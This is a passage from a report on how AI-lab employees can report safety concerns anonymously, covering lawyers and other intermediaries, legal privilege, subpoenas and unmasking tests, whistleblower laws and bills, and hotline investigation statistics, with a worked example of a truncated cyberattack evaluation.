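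Their positive result is weaker, showing that the report can almost certainly arrive while the chance of exposing the reporter can be made small, provided the attacker has only limited computing time beyond what the participants use. The construction also assumes a perfect way to scramble a program so that people can run it but learn nothing about how it works. Nobody has such a method, so nobody can build the system today. An AI developer that wants a verifiably anonymous channel still has to decide whom its staff must trust, and can reduce the risk by dividing that trust among organizations that are unlikely to collude.

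## Reporting through lawyers and other intermediaries

A reporter can also send a report through an intermediary they trust. The intermediary usually learns who the reporter is and checks whether their account is consistent. The intermediary then removes details that could identify the reporter, passes on the rest and relays the recipient's questions. Because the intermediary keeps the reporter's identity confidential, the report is anonymous to the people who read it afterward.

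A lawyer who has checked a reporter's identity and job could assure the European AI Office that an unsigned report comes from an employee, without giving a name. Reporting software does not provide this assurance. A careful intermediary can also notice when a sentence would identify the reporter, which encryption cannot do. However, one more person then knows the reporter's name, and the law protects that knowledge much better if the person is a lawyer.

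### The SEC's rule on anonymous tips

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people whose information leads to large penalties. According to the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *What Does Anonymous SEC Whistleblowing Involve?*, the award is 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when sanctions exceed $1 million. Anonymous reporters can qualify only if a lawyer represents them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for submitting original information* (2024) sets out the steps:

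1. The reporter fills in the SEC's tip form, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to the lawyer.
2. The lawyer verifies the reporter's identity, reviews the form and submits the information.
3. The lawyer must hand over the signed form within seven days if the SEC asks for it because it is concerned that the reporter may have knowingly lied. The reporter has to consent to this in advance.
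4. If the case produces sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC publishes a notice. The reporter then has 90 days to claim an award and must give their name on the claim.

A researcher can therefore remain anonymous to the SEC throughout an investigation. An SEC lawyer who has never known a source's name cannot accidentally reveal it, but could still expose the source by showing an executive a page in the source's handwriting. The third step is the weak point because it requires only that the SEC be concerned about lying, and an employer under investigation has a strong reason to encourage that concern.

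Once the SEC knows a whistleblower's name, it must generally keep the name confidential. The rule, reproduced by FindLaw, makes exceptions, for example when a court case requires the SEC to disclose the information to the defendant. The SEC may also share the information with other authorities, and foreign authorities are not bound by the American confidentiality requirement.

Almost a quarter of SEC whistleblower award recipients had reported anonymously through a lawyer, according to the SEC's 2016 report to Congress, cited in National Law Review. A researcher who doesn't want an award can send an unsigned tip without a lawyer, but only tips filed under the whistleblower program get additional confidentiality protections, according to the SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* (2024).

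The SEC enforces securities law, so a skipped safety test concerns it mainly if the company misled investors about its testing. It can also have authority over employment terms. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's confidentiality agreements illegally stopped staff from warning regulators, according to AIWI, and nobody has announced any action on the complaint.

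### Attorney-client privilege

Attorney-client privilege generally prevents a court from forcing a client or lawyer to reveal what they told each other in confidence about legal advice. A researcher can tell a lawyer everything, including facts that would identify them, and decide later what to report. The company's lawyer is the wrong person for this because that lawyer represents the company.

Attorney-client privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer more than it protects the client's name. *Dietz v. Doe* (Talmadge, 1997) concerned a lawyer who refused to name a client apparently involved in a fatal road accident. The Washington Supreme Court held that a client's name is ordinarily not privileged, with a narrow exception for cases where giving the name would also reveal the substance of what the client said. A researcher might fit this exception if the lawyer is asked which client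 told them about a skipped test, because giving the name would confirm what the researcher said.

California law may be less helpful. Alexi's *Can an attorney disclose the identity of an anonymous client?* quotes a 2013 California decision that describes an exception for clients whose names would implicate them in unlawful activities. A researcher who has done nothing wrong could find it harder to qualify for that exception.

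Clients can also lose the privilege by letting other people into the conversation, yet a lawyer may need an engineer to explain the problem. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* tells insiders that a lawyer can consult technical experts under privilege, but that is probably too simple. In a 2018 ruling summarized in McGuireWoods' *Attorney-Client Privilege/Work Product Case Summary Database*, a federal court in California accepted that the privilege can cover a third party who is needed to interpret the client's statements for the lawyer, but not one who only gives their own advice about the client's situation. The privilege may therefore cover an expert who explains an evaluation to the lawyer but not one who tells the researcher whether to worry.

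Attorney-client privilege also does not protect a client who uses a lawyer to break the law. This crime-fraud exception applies only if the client intended a crime or fraud and sought the lawyer's help with it, according to the ABA Journal's *How the crime-fraud exception can threaten attorney-client privilege*. Most courts require only prima facie evidence, a fairly low standard. But lawyers may explain the legal consequences of a plan, so a researcher can safely ask whether copying a memo would be legal, but could lose the privilege by asking for help selling it to a competitor.

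### Trade secrets

An employer could sue over trade secrets in a safety report. The U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions* (2018) gives people immunity under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official. They must do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The disclosure to an official may be indirect, so a lawyer can pass the secret on.

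The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* also extends the immunity to contractors and consultants. Employers have to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements, and they cannot recover exemplary damages or attorney fees from an employee they failed to notify.

The phrase "violation of law" is a serious limit, because many of the gravest AI risks are not yet illegal, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. Skipping a test that a large developer's own published framework required would count, as a breach of SB 53. The immunity has other gaps too:

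- It lists only American officials, so it does not appear to cover a report to the European AI Office.
- It does not mention journalists, evaluators or support groups.
- It applies to trade secret law, and its wording does not rule out a claim for breach of a confidentiality agreement.
- It does not excuse unlawful access, so a researcher who breaks into a restricted folder for evidence is still liable for that.

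### Support groups and technical experts

AIWI lists three organizations that offer AI insiders free, privileged legal advice and can help with legal costs. All three allow an anonymous first consultation. AIWI's *LASST* describes a fund that specializes in AI safety and American legal issues, and can pay for technical consultants and for responding to subpoenas. The Signals Network also helps with security, living costs and dealing with the media.

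The third organization, Psst, takes concerns through an encrypted form that only its legal team can decrypt, according to AIWI's *Psst.org*. TIME reports that users can talk to a lawyer immediately or ask Psst to do nothing until someone else brings a similar concern. Psst had five employees when Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* profiled it.

Conversations with AIWI itself are not legally privileged. Its *Contact Hub* warns people who want help choosing an organization to leave out the details of their concern, because the conversation could come out in later legal proceedings.

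AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes the group's anonymous question service. An insider submits a question through a GlobaLeaks site that accepts only Tor connections, then discusses it with AIWI's staff over anonymous calling software. The staff look for independent experts, who must accept confidentiality terms before seeing the question. The staff then relay the experts' answers through the site. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

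AIWI asks users to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague who read their question could tell who had asked it. In its example, Tom works at the fictional Omega AI Labs, which doesn't publish its evaluations. He asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" AIWI's staff help him turn this into questions about when any developer should publish and what leading ones have done. The experts can answer usefully without knowing that Omega exists. But their answers only help Tom decide what to do, and nobody has reported anything yet.

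The experts promise confidentiality by contract, which does not give them legal privilege. AIWI's *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns* says the organization can find a lawyer for an employee who is still worried and, where the law allows, introduce the same experts to that lawyer.

### Evaluators, journalists and ombuds offices

An external evaluator would need much less explanation. In early 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with their participation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. An intermediary could similarly tell a recipient whether the details it removed matter.

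A White House accord of September 2026 commits companies to working with an independent evaluator or auditor, according to Koch and two co-authors, so evaluators may soon be in contact with more staff. But evaluators depend on the developers for access, and no special privilege covers what employees tell them. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of its contact at METR is a reason for caution.

Journalists can bring public pressure, and some accept documents through SecureDrop. Many states, including California, have shield laws that help journalists refuse to name their sources, though the protection varies by state. Journalists also have to check the story, often by asking the company about it, and their questions may reveal what the source knew.

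An ombuds office is a neutral body within an organization that hears concerns informally. It could tell a senior manager that the company has a problem with its evaluations without saying who raised it. No major AI developer is publicly known to offer one to its safety staff. American courts have been reluctant to grant these offices a legal privilege to keep what they hear confidential, and in 1997 a federal appeals court refused to recognize such a privilege for the ombuds office at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas.

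### A concern before and after rewriting

In the invented example, forty people had access to an evaluation, fifteen of them were on the project, and Robin had raised the problem in a meeting. Suppose the reporter is Sam, a quiet member of the team, who gives a lawyer this draft:

> On 12 March our model scored 31% on the cyberattack test. The safety framework's limit is 50%, so we cleared it for release. But our test software cuts off tool output after 2,000 characters. I reran the test that night with the full output and got 58%. Robin brought up the problem on Thursday, and the team lead said it could wait.

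Tool output is the information that a model gets back from the programs it uses. After consulting an engineer, the lawyer sends a state regulator this version:

> The developer released its latest model after finding that it scored below the cyberattack limit in its published safety framework. The test software cut off some of the tool output, which can lower the score, so the true score may be above the limit. The test transcripts should show where the output stops, and a rerun with the full output would show how much the cutoff affected the score.

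| Detail in the draft | Lawyer's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Date and score | Remove | The regulator can get both from the company |
| Limit in the safety framework | Keep | It is public and shows which rule the company may have broken |
| Cut in the tool output | Keep, without the number of characters | The regulator could not find the fault without it |
| Rerun and its result | Remove | Only Sam did it |
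| Thursday's meeting | Remove | It narrows the list to the team and draws attention to Robin |
| "Our" and "we" | Remove | They suggest that the writer is on the team |

The rerun would have identified Sam, but any of the forty people who noticed the fault could have written the new version. If each of the 25 people outside the project is as likely to have sent it as a quiet team member, Sam's probability is 1/53, or 1.9%. Robin's falls from 50% to 14/53, or 26%. Robin is still the main suspect, because the managers remember the meeting even though the report leaves it out. Sam also remains at risk because an investigator could search the company's logs for anyone who had run the test with the full output.

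A regulator that can demand the transcripts has enough to act on, but a journalist has much less, since the company could reply that the test was sound and the journalist would have no figure to dispute this. Both have lost the best evidence of how serious the fault is, because the cut might have lowered the score by one point or by 27.

The lawyer could partly replace that evidence by asking an independent expert how much missing tool output typically lowers scores on such tests. The expert's estimate would be less precise than Sam's result, but it would not help identify Sam.

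### What an intermediary costs

Legal fees in retaliation cases commonly range from $20,000 to $200,000, according to AIWI. The three support organizations can reduce these fees or pay them in full, but they choose which cases to take. Third Opinion's experts may need several weeks to answer, which is too long if the company plans to release the model within days.

Rewriting can also introduce mistakes. If Sam's lawyer wrote that the test's instructions were incomplete, when the fault was in the tool output, the regulator would ask for the wrong records. The company could then truthfully reply that its instructions were complete. Sam should check the final wording before the lawyer sends it.

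Confidentiality agreements may prevent staff from speaking to an intermediary who isn't a lawyer. After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo said he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. The A.V. Club reported on similar restrictions at Google DeepMind in *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* (November 2026). The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would make restrictive agreements unenforceable against the reports it protects, according to AIWI.

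An intermediary is one more person whom an employer can pressure, a hacker can target or a court can question. AIWI generally recommends approaching one organization at a time, so that fewer people know about the case. Reporters can also withhold their names during the first consultation and write from a new email account on a personal device. Those who want an SEC award will eventually have to give the lawyer their names, because the lawyer has to verify their identity before submitting the tip.

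## When the law can force a reporter's identity to be revealed

A court can order a hotline company to hand over the records it holds, but not records that were never made. In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded that Open Whisper Systems, which then ran the encrypted messaging app Signal, provide information about a user. The organization could supply only the dates the user had registered and last connected, because it kept almost nothing else.

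Deleting records gives weaker protection than never making them. A company that expects a lawsuit must generally keep relevant records, and a court can override its normal deletion schedule. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order lasted until September. If a reporter had used ChatGPT to disguise a draft and then deleted the chat, OpenAI might still have had a copy.

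Some courts can also order an operator to start keeping records. In 2021 the Swiss email company Proton, which did not normally log IP addresses, had to record the IP address of a French climate activist and give it to the authorities. A hotline company that chooses not to log IP addresses could face a similar order. If reporters connect through Tor, the log would contain only the IP address of a Tor relay.

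### Ways to demand a name

Suppose the researcher who noticed a skipped safety test reports it through a hotline's website from home. Someone trying to identify the researcher usually needs two subpoenas, which are formal demands for documents or testimony. The first goes to the hotline company, for the network address and time of the connection. The second goes to the internet provider, for the name of the customer who was using that address. In federal civil cases, a lawyer can issue a subpoena without asking a judge first, though the recipient can object. Cable companies must notify a subscriber before giving their name to a private litigant, so the researcher may have a chance to challenge the demand. If the hotline company has no record of the address, these subpoenas won't identify the researcher.

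Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must give relevant documents to the other. If someone harmed by an AI model sued its developer, the plaintiff's lawyers would probably ask for every internal warning about the model, including hotline reports. A company must produce documents under its "control", which can include those a contractor holds for it. The judge may allow only the lawyers to see the documents or order the company to black out names. But the facts in a report can still identify its author, and if the report becomes a trial exhibit, former colleagues may read it.

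The lawyers might also want to question the reporter as a witness. In *Doe v. 2TheMart.com* (2001), a federal court in Washington State refused to unmask people who had posted on an investors' message board but were not parties to the lawsuit. The court required the party seeking their names to act in good faith and to need the information for a central claim or defense. The information also had to be directly relevant and unavailable from any other source.

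A reporter has less protection in a criminal inquiry. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime, so a developer that regards a report as theft can go to the FBI. Prosecutors can use a grand jury subpoena to get a customer's name, payment details and connection times from a communications provider. They need a court order for most other account records and generally a warrant for the contents of messages. A judge can forbid the provider from warning the customer. State shield laws for journalists do not bind federal grand juries, and in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not excuse journalists from testifying before them.

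A developer that doesn't know who leaked a document can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to find out who Doe is. Apple did this in 2004 after websites published details of an unreleased music product, and sought emails from one site's email provider. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court blocked the demand. It held that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, prevents private litigants from getting the contents of emails from a provider, and that the state's shield law covered the websites. The court also found that Apple had not exhausted other ways of finding the source. Requiring a company to try those first protects journalists, but it also gives an employer a reason to start by questioning its own staff.

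Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person accused in a report can request the personal data the company holds about them, along with any available information about its source. The company may withhold details whose disclosure would harm the rights of others, including the reporter. But it has to decide which details those are, and a team lead accused of dismissing a failed test, for example, may be able to identify the reporter from a single sentence about a meeting.

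In 2018, before the EU had a common whistleblower law, a German labor court ruled that a car manufacturer could not refuse an employee's request for their data just by referring to whistleblower protection in general. It had to explain which information it was withholding and why. Italy has since restricted access requests that would expose a whistleblower. British law, which matters for Google DeepMind's staff in London, lets an organization withhold information about another person unless that person consents or disclosure is reasonable without consent. California's privacy law also gives employees access to their data, but it requires a company to disclose only the categories of sources, not their identities.

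### The Dendrite and Cahill tests

The US Constitution protects anonymous speech, so a plaintiff who sues an unknown speaker usually has to show that the case has some substance before learning the speaker's name. Two state court decisions have shaped how much the plaintiff must show.

*Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001) concerned a software company that sued people who had criticized it on a Yahoo message board. A New Jersey appeals court set out five steps:

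1. The plaintiff tries to notify the anonymous speaker, for example on the same message board, and gives them time to respond.
2. The plaintiff identifies the exact statements it objects to.
3. The plaintiff states a claim that would be legally valid if its allegations were true.
4. The plaintiff produces evidence for each element of that claim.
5. The court weighs the right to speak anonymously against the strength of the case and the need for the name.

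The court refused to identify the speaker because Dendrite had not shown that the posts harmed it.

In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a Delaware town councilman wanted the name of someone who had written online about his "mental deterioration". The state's Supreme Court required him to try to notify the writer and to present enough evidence to survive summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can reject a claim without a trial. He did not have to prove facts that depended on knowing who the writer was, such as whether the writer had lied deliberately. The court dropped the final weighing step because it thought the evidence requirement protected speakers enough. It ruled for the writer because reasonable readers would have taken the posts as opinion.

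The weighing step could decide a case about AI safety. A developer with good evidence that a post revealed a trade secret might pass the *Cahill* test, but a judge applying *Dendrite* could still keep the author anonymous because the post exposed a serious danger or because retaliation was likely.

Courts differ on which test to use. New Hampshire's Supreme Court adopted *Dendrite*, while an Arizona appeals court combined *Cahill*'s evidence requirement with a weighing step. California's appeals courts generally require evidence for each element of the claim but no separate weighing. In 2017, they decided two cases about reviews on Glassdoor, where employees rate their employers anonymously. The game company Machine Zone failed to unmask a reviewer because it had not shown that the review contained confidential information. ZL Technologies, which sells email archiving software, succeeded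 because it had enough evidence that some statements about it were false and defamatory.

A researcher who publicly describes a general problem would therefore be harder to unmask than one who posts an internal memo. These tests come mostly from cases about public posts, and it is less clear how far they protect a private report to a hotline. They also restrict only what a court will order, so a developer can search its own logs without satisfying either test.

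### What confidentiality laws promise

Section 21F of the US Securities Exchange Act forbids the SEC from disclosing information that "could reasonably be expected to reveal" a whistleblower's identity, which covers identifying details as well as names. It makes exceptions for defendants and other authorities, and also allows prosecutors to present this information to a grand jury and share it with witnesses or defendants during a criminal investigation.

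This duty binds the SEC and the authorities it shares information with, but not the employer. SEC Rule 21F-17 partly fills this gap by forbidding anyone to impede people from contacting the agency about possible violations. In 2017 the Seattle bank HomeStreet settled charges under this rule after questioning staff to find out who had gone to the SEC and suggesting that it might not pay one person's legal costs. It paid $500,000 to settle these charges and others about its accounting.

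The EU Whistleblower Directive, which member states carry out through their own laws, places duties on employers as well as authorities:

- **Article 6** lets each country decide whether organizations must accept anonymous reports. It also protects people who report anonymously and are later identified, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true.
- **Article 9** requires internal channels to keep the reporter's identity confidential and to prevent unauthorized staff from gaining access.
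- **Article 16** forbids disclosing the reporter's identity, or anything from which someone could deduce it, beyond authorized staff without the reporter's explicit consent. The exception is a necessary and proportionate legal obligation in an official investigation or court case, including to protect the accused person's right to a defense. The authority must normally warn the reporter first and explain its reasons in writing, unless a warning would endanger the case.

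The directive began to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026, more than eight months after the European AI Office opened its reporting tool. Anyone who reported earlier had to rely on other grounds, such as a related breach of data protection or product safety law. People who report to EU bodies qualify for protection on the same terms as those who report to national authorities. But a researcher employed in California would probably struggle to enforce that protection against an American employer.

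SB 53's protections for anonymous reporters don't prevent a court from ordering disclosure. The act requires an anonymous internal channel but, as LawAI notes, doesn't forbid a developer from looking for the reporter. It exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests and requires the Attorney General to anonymize the annual summary of them. According to the National Law Review's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), officers and directors accused of wrongdoing don't receive the developer's quarterly summaries.

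SB 53 sets no confidentiality rules for reports to the state, but an older section of California's Labor Code partly protects people who call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The office, or the agency to which it refers the call, must keep the caller's identity confidential during its initial review. The section does not cover what happens afterward. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that California could still add secure, anonymous channels and strong confidentiality policies as it implements the act.

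### Federal bills

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would ban retaliation against employees and contractors who report AI-related violations of federal law, security weaknesses or a failure to respond to a serious danger. It does not address anonymity, confidentiality or attempts to identify a reporter. If an employee complained of retaliation, the Labor Department would have to notify the employer.

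Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the bill in May 2025. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), lists it as still in committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose many amendments to the bill, but none would require anyone to keep a reporter's identity secret. One proposed amendment, modeled on Rule 21F-17, would forbid employers from impeding or discouraging protected reports. The HomeStreet case suggests that such a rule could be used against an employer that tries to identify a reporter, even if the employer never punishes anyone.

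The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, contains a similar ban on retaliation and also does not address reporters' identities. It would create a confidential way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents to a federal AI center, which would have to restrict the information to staff who need it. The draft does not specify whether employees could use this route anonymously. It would also stop states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years, which might end SB 53's requirement for an anonymous channel but leave California's general whistleblower law in force.

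Representatives Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four others later introduced a bill with similar transparency and independent verification rules, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no whistleblower protections. The bill would block new state obligations on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and the summary names SB 53 as a target. It is unclear whether an internal reporting channel would count as incident reporting. By September, three senators were negotiating another bipartisan safety bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

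### Why anonymity can weaken a retaliation claim

An employee who claims retaliation usually has to show that the employer knew or suspected they had made a report. This becomes harder to prove as the reporting channel gets better at hiding its users' identities.

The Senate bill borrows its procedures from an aviation whistleblower law. Under the Labor Department's rules for that law, an employee must show that the employer "knew or suspected" that they had made a protected report, and that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's action, meaning that it played some part. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), which concerned a financial whistleblower law with the same standard, the Supreme Court held that employees don't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate, though they still have to connect the report to the employer's decision.

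In the invented example, Robin raised a problem in a meeting and a colleague, Sam, reported it anonymously. If the company fires Sam a month later, it can answer a retaliation claim by saying it thought Robin was the reporter. Sam would need evidence that someone suspected Sam, such as a message between managers or a record that security staff had searched Sam's laptop. The company holds any such evidence, and Sam may not be able to get it without first filing a claim.

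Several courts have allowed retaliation claims by workers whose employers only suspected them of complaining. In *Reich v. Hoy Shoe* (1994), a federal appeals court held that an employer breaks workplace safety law if it punishes someone it suspects of complaining to the safety regulator. In *Brock v. Richardson* (1987), another court protected a worker whose employer wrongly believed he had complained about pay. California's general whistleblower law expressly covers an employee if the employer "believes" the employee has disclosed information or may do so. This could protect Robin if the company thought Robin had gone to a regulator. SB 53's retaliation clause has no such wording.

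The Senate bill prohibits retaliation "because of any lawful act done by the covered individual", which might not cover someone punished for a report they never made. Robin could rely on the remark in the meeting instead, because the bill also protects people who raise concerns with a supervisor.

Gitau and colleagues want the bill to presume retaliation when an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a protected report. California has had a similar rule since 2024. The presumption would help Sam, because the company would have to produce evidence that the dismissal had another cause. The company could still win by showing that nobody involved had suspected Sam. An employer that waited four months would avoid the presumption.

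A reporter can also identify themselves later, if they have kept proof that they wrote the report. A hotline password or a dated copy held by a lawyer may be enough. Another form of proof is a hash, a short code that software calculates from a piece of text. Sam could combine their name with a long random password, calculate the hash and include it in the report. Nobody could work out Sam's name from the hash, but Sam could later reveal the name and password, and anyone could check that they produce the same hash. Sam would have to keep the password safe, because an investigator who found it could also use it to prove that Sam wrote the report.

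If a reporter proves after being dismissed that they wrote the report, that does not show the employer knew this when it dismissed them. A reporter who expects to be exposed might therefore tell the company in writing, preferably through a lawyer, before it acts against them. For example, Sam might do this when investigators start interviewing all fifteen people on the project. The company could then no longer claim it didn't know Sam was the reporter, but Sam could not become anonymous again.

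European law makes later identification more useful. Under Article 21 of the directive, a person who shows that they reported and then suffered harm at work does not have to prove that the report led to the harm; the employer has to prove that it had legitimate reasons for what it did. The employer could still argue that it didn't know who reported, but it would need evidence.

The table shows what someone could demand from each channel. Most of the protections have exceptions for criminal investigations.

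| Channel | Record held | Who can demand it | What protection applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside hotline company | The report, later messages and perhaps a network address or phone number | The employer, under its contract; litigants; prosecutors; in Europe, the accused person for data about themselves | Contract terms and court orders limiting access; Article 16 in the EU |
| Developer's own form or systems | The report, access logs, emails and chats | The employer already has them; litigants and prosecutors can demand them | Company policy and court orders limiting access; Article 16 in the EU |
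| SEC, through a lawyer | The unsigned tip at the SEC; the reporter's name and signed form with the lawyer | The SEC, if it suspects deliberate lying; courts and prosecutors | Section 21F, and privilege for legal advice |
| California Attorney General | The report and any name given | Courts and prosecutors; other agencies may receive it by referral | Confidentiality during the initial review of hotline calls; exemption from public-records requests for covered employees' reports |
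| European AI Office | The report, inbox messages and any connection data | Courts and investigators; the accused person for data about themselves | The office's own confidentiality commitments and EU data protection rules |
| Journalist using SecureDrop | Submissions the journalist has not deleted, and the time of the latest message | Litigants and prosecutors | State shield laws, which do not bind federal grand juries |
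| Public post on a website | Account details and perhaps a network address | A plaintiff suing "John Doe"; prosecutors | *Dendrite*, *Cahill* or a similar test in civil cases |
| AIWI's Third Opinion | Questions and answers, until 21 days of inactivity | Litigants and prosecutors | No legal privilege; the Tor-only site hides the user's network address |

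## Investigating a report without exposing its author

An investigator has to find out whether a report is true, but the questions that would settle this would often identify the reporter. Suppose Sam sends the lawyer's careful version of the cyberattack report to the company's own hotline. It says only that the test software cut off some of the tool output, which may have lowered the model's score. An investigator would reasonably ask how the reporter knows that the cut matters. A truthful answer would identify Sam, the only person who reran the test with the full output. Asking for the results would turn up a file that Sam created, and asking who else knows about the problem would lead to Robin and Thursday's meeting.

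A report's investigability is how far someone can check and act on it, given what it says and whether they can question its author. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts anonymous allegations about nuclear plants but prefers to know who sent them. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, the agency wants to be sure it has understood an allegation before it sends inspectors, and sometimes contacts the source again during an investigation.

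### How often investigators confirm anonymous reports

Much of the data comes from hotline companies. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. At the median organization, 55% of reports were anonymous. The reporter returned to the system at least once in only 31% of those cases, so in about seven in ten, any question the investigator posted went unanswered. The return rate was up from 26% the year before but below its 2019 peak of 36%. Safecall (2026) found a similar share of anonymous reports, 56%. Both companies count only their own customers' reports.

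Investigators at the median organization substantiated (found at least partly correct) 34% of anonymous reports and 50% of named ones. The gap also existed in 2016, when NAVEX's figures were 36% and 47%, according to Turteltaub.

These percentages leave out reports that investigators closed for lack of information. If 30 of 100 anonymous reports were too vague to check, and investigators substantiated 34% of the rest, they would have substantiated about 24 of the 100. NAVEX's comparison may therefore understate how much harder anonymous reports are to investigate.

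People report different things anonymously than they do under their names, as NAVEX's figures for 2025 show, so removing the name from a report doesn't necessarily lower its chances from 50% to 34%. The table counts every report equally, so organizations with many reports influence it more than they influence the medians.

| Subject of the report | Share that is anonymous | Share substantiated |
|---|---|---|
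| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 18% | 69% |
| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Harassment | 41% | 45% |
| Unfair competition | 52% | 33% |
| Human rights | 54% | 38% |

People usually sign reports of imminent threats, which investigators can often confirm. They are much more likely to report discrimination anonymously, and it is harder to prove. NAVEX's figures for all 24 subjects suggest that, if a name made no difference within any subject, investigators would still substantiate roughly 49% of anonymous reports and 54% of named ones. The difference in subjects therefore explains only about 5 points of the 16-point gap, so most of the gap must have other causes.

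The way reports arrive may partly explain why investigators substantiate named reports more often than anonymous ones. NAVEX separately groups reports made by neither phone nor website, usually in person. Only 3% of these reports are anonymous. Investigators substantiate 60% of the group, perhaps because a manager has often looked into the matter before recording it. The pattern reverses between web and phone reports. Web reports are more often anonymous (71% against 50%), yet investigators substantiate a larger share of them (39% against 33%). Reporters also choose whether to give their names, and someone with only a suspicion may prefer not to sign it. An employer may also try harder to confirm a complaint when it knows a particular person is waiting for the result.

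The academic study *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses similar data from a hotline provider, covering nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed American firms. Researchers writing in CFO, a publication for finance executives, found in NAVEX's data that secondhand reports were almost 50% more likely than firsthand ones to be substantiated. This is encouraging for anonymity because a colleague who had heard about the flaw from Sam could report it. The facts would still point to Sam, but Sam could truthfully deny having sent the report. However, the finding has the same weakness as NAVEX's comparison, because people may report only the hearsay they find most convincing.

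An experiment can separate the effect of anonymity from differences in who reports anonymously and what they report. In *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility*, investigators judged anonymous reporters less credible than named ones when messages went only one way. When investigators and reporters could exchange messages, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Investigators also allocated similar resources to both kinds of report. An anonymous reporter who answers questions may therefore lose little credibility, though the experiment measured investigators' impressions and not whether they reached the right conclusion.

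### What a continuing conversation reveals

A company needs a two-way channel with the reporter to send the monthly updates that SB 53 requires. LawAI expects the updates to reassure employees that the company is taking a concern seriously, and to let them take it elsewhere if the response is inadequate. At the median organization in NAVEX's data, a typical case closes in 28 days, so many reporters would need only one update. But bribery cases typically take 68 days, and a dispute about a model evaluation could last as long.

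Four yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one person among fifteen if each answer rules out about half of those who remain. The questions can all seem harmless, such as whether the reporter attended a meeting, has read a transcript, works in a particular office or joined before the summer. Investigators should therefore ask only what they need to know, and reporters should be able to decline a question without the case being closed.

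The timing of replies is another clue to who wrote the report. Suppose Sam answers each monthly update over the company network, and each of the other fourteen people on the project has a 20% chance of being connected at any time. On average, 2.8 of them would be connected when Sam sent the first reply, 0.6 would be connected for both of the first two, and 0.1 for all three. After three months, there would be an 89% chance that only Sam had been connected every time. Sam can avoid this by replying from a personal device outside the company network.

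A dishonest investigator could also use an update as bait, for example by telling the reporter that the company will delete a certain log on Friday and then checking who opens it before then. Even an honest update can expose the reporter if they repeat details that their colleagues have not heard.

The quarterly account for officers and directors could expose a reporter because it may cover only one or two reports. If it mentioned missing tool output in the cyberattack test, anyone who had heard about Thursday's meeting would think of Robin. The company could instead describe what its investigators found in the transcripts and what it changed as a result. Directors could then judge the response without reading the reporter's version of events.

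### What a sudden audit reveals

An audit that follows soon after a report can also give the reporter away. Richter and Kusner would reduce this risk by having the auditor choose its targets partly at random.

In Richter and Kusner's model, the auditor repeatedly chooses what to audit next, which can be a whole company or a single team or safety process within one. The adversary is the audited organization, which watches the sequence of audits and tries to guess whether somebody filed a particular report. They assume that it already knows the auditor's method and settings, and every other report.

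The auditor's choices have to meet a standard called (0, δ)-differential privacy, which limits how much one report can change what an observer sees:

Pr[M(R) ∈ A] ≤ Pr[M(R′) ∈ A] + δ

Here R and R′ are two sets of reports that differ by a single report, M is the auditor's method, and A is any group of possible audit sequences. A single report may raise the probability of any such group by at most δ. The zero is the value of a second setting, ε, which in the general definition also allows the probability to grow by a constant factor.

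Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the report exists, so a blind guess would be right half the time. Let t be the probability that it detects a report that exists, and f the probability that it raises a false alarm when there is none. Its chance of being right is then:

½ × t + ½ × (1 − f) = ½ + ½ × (t − f)

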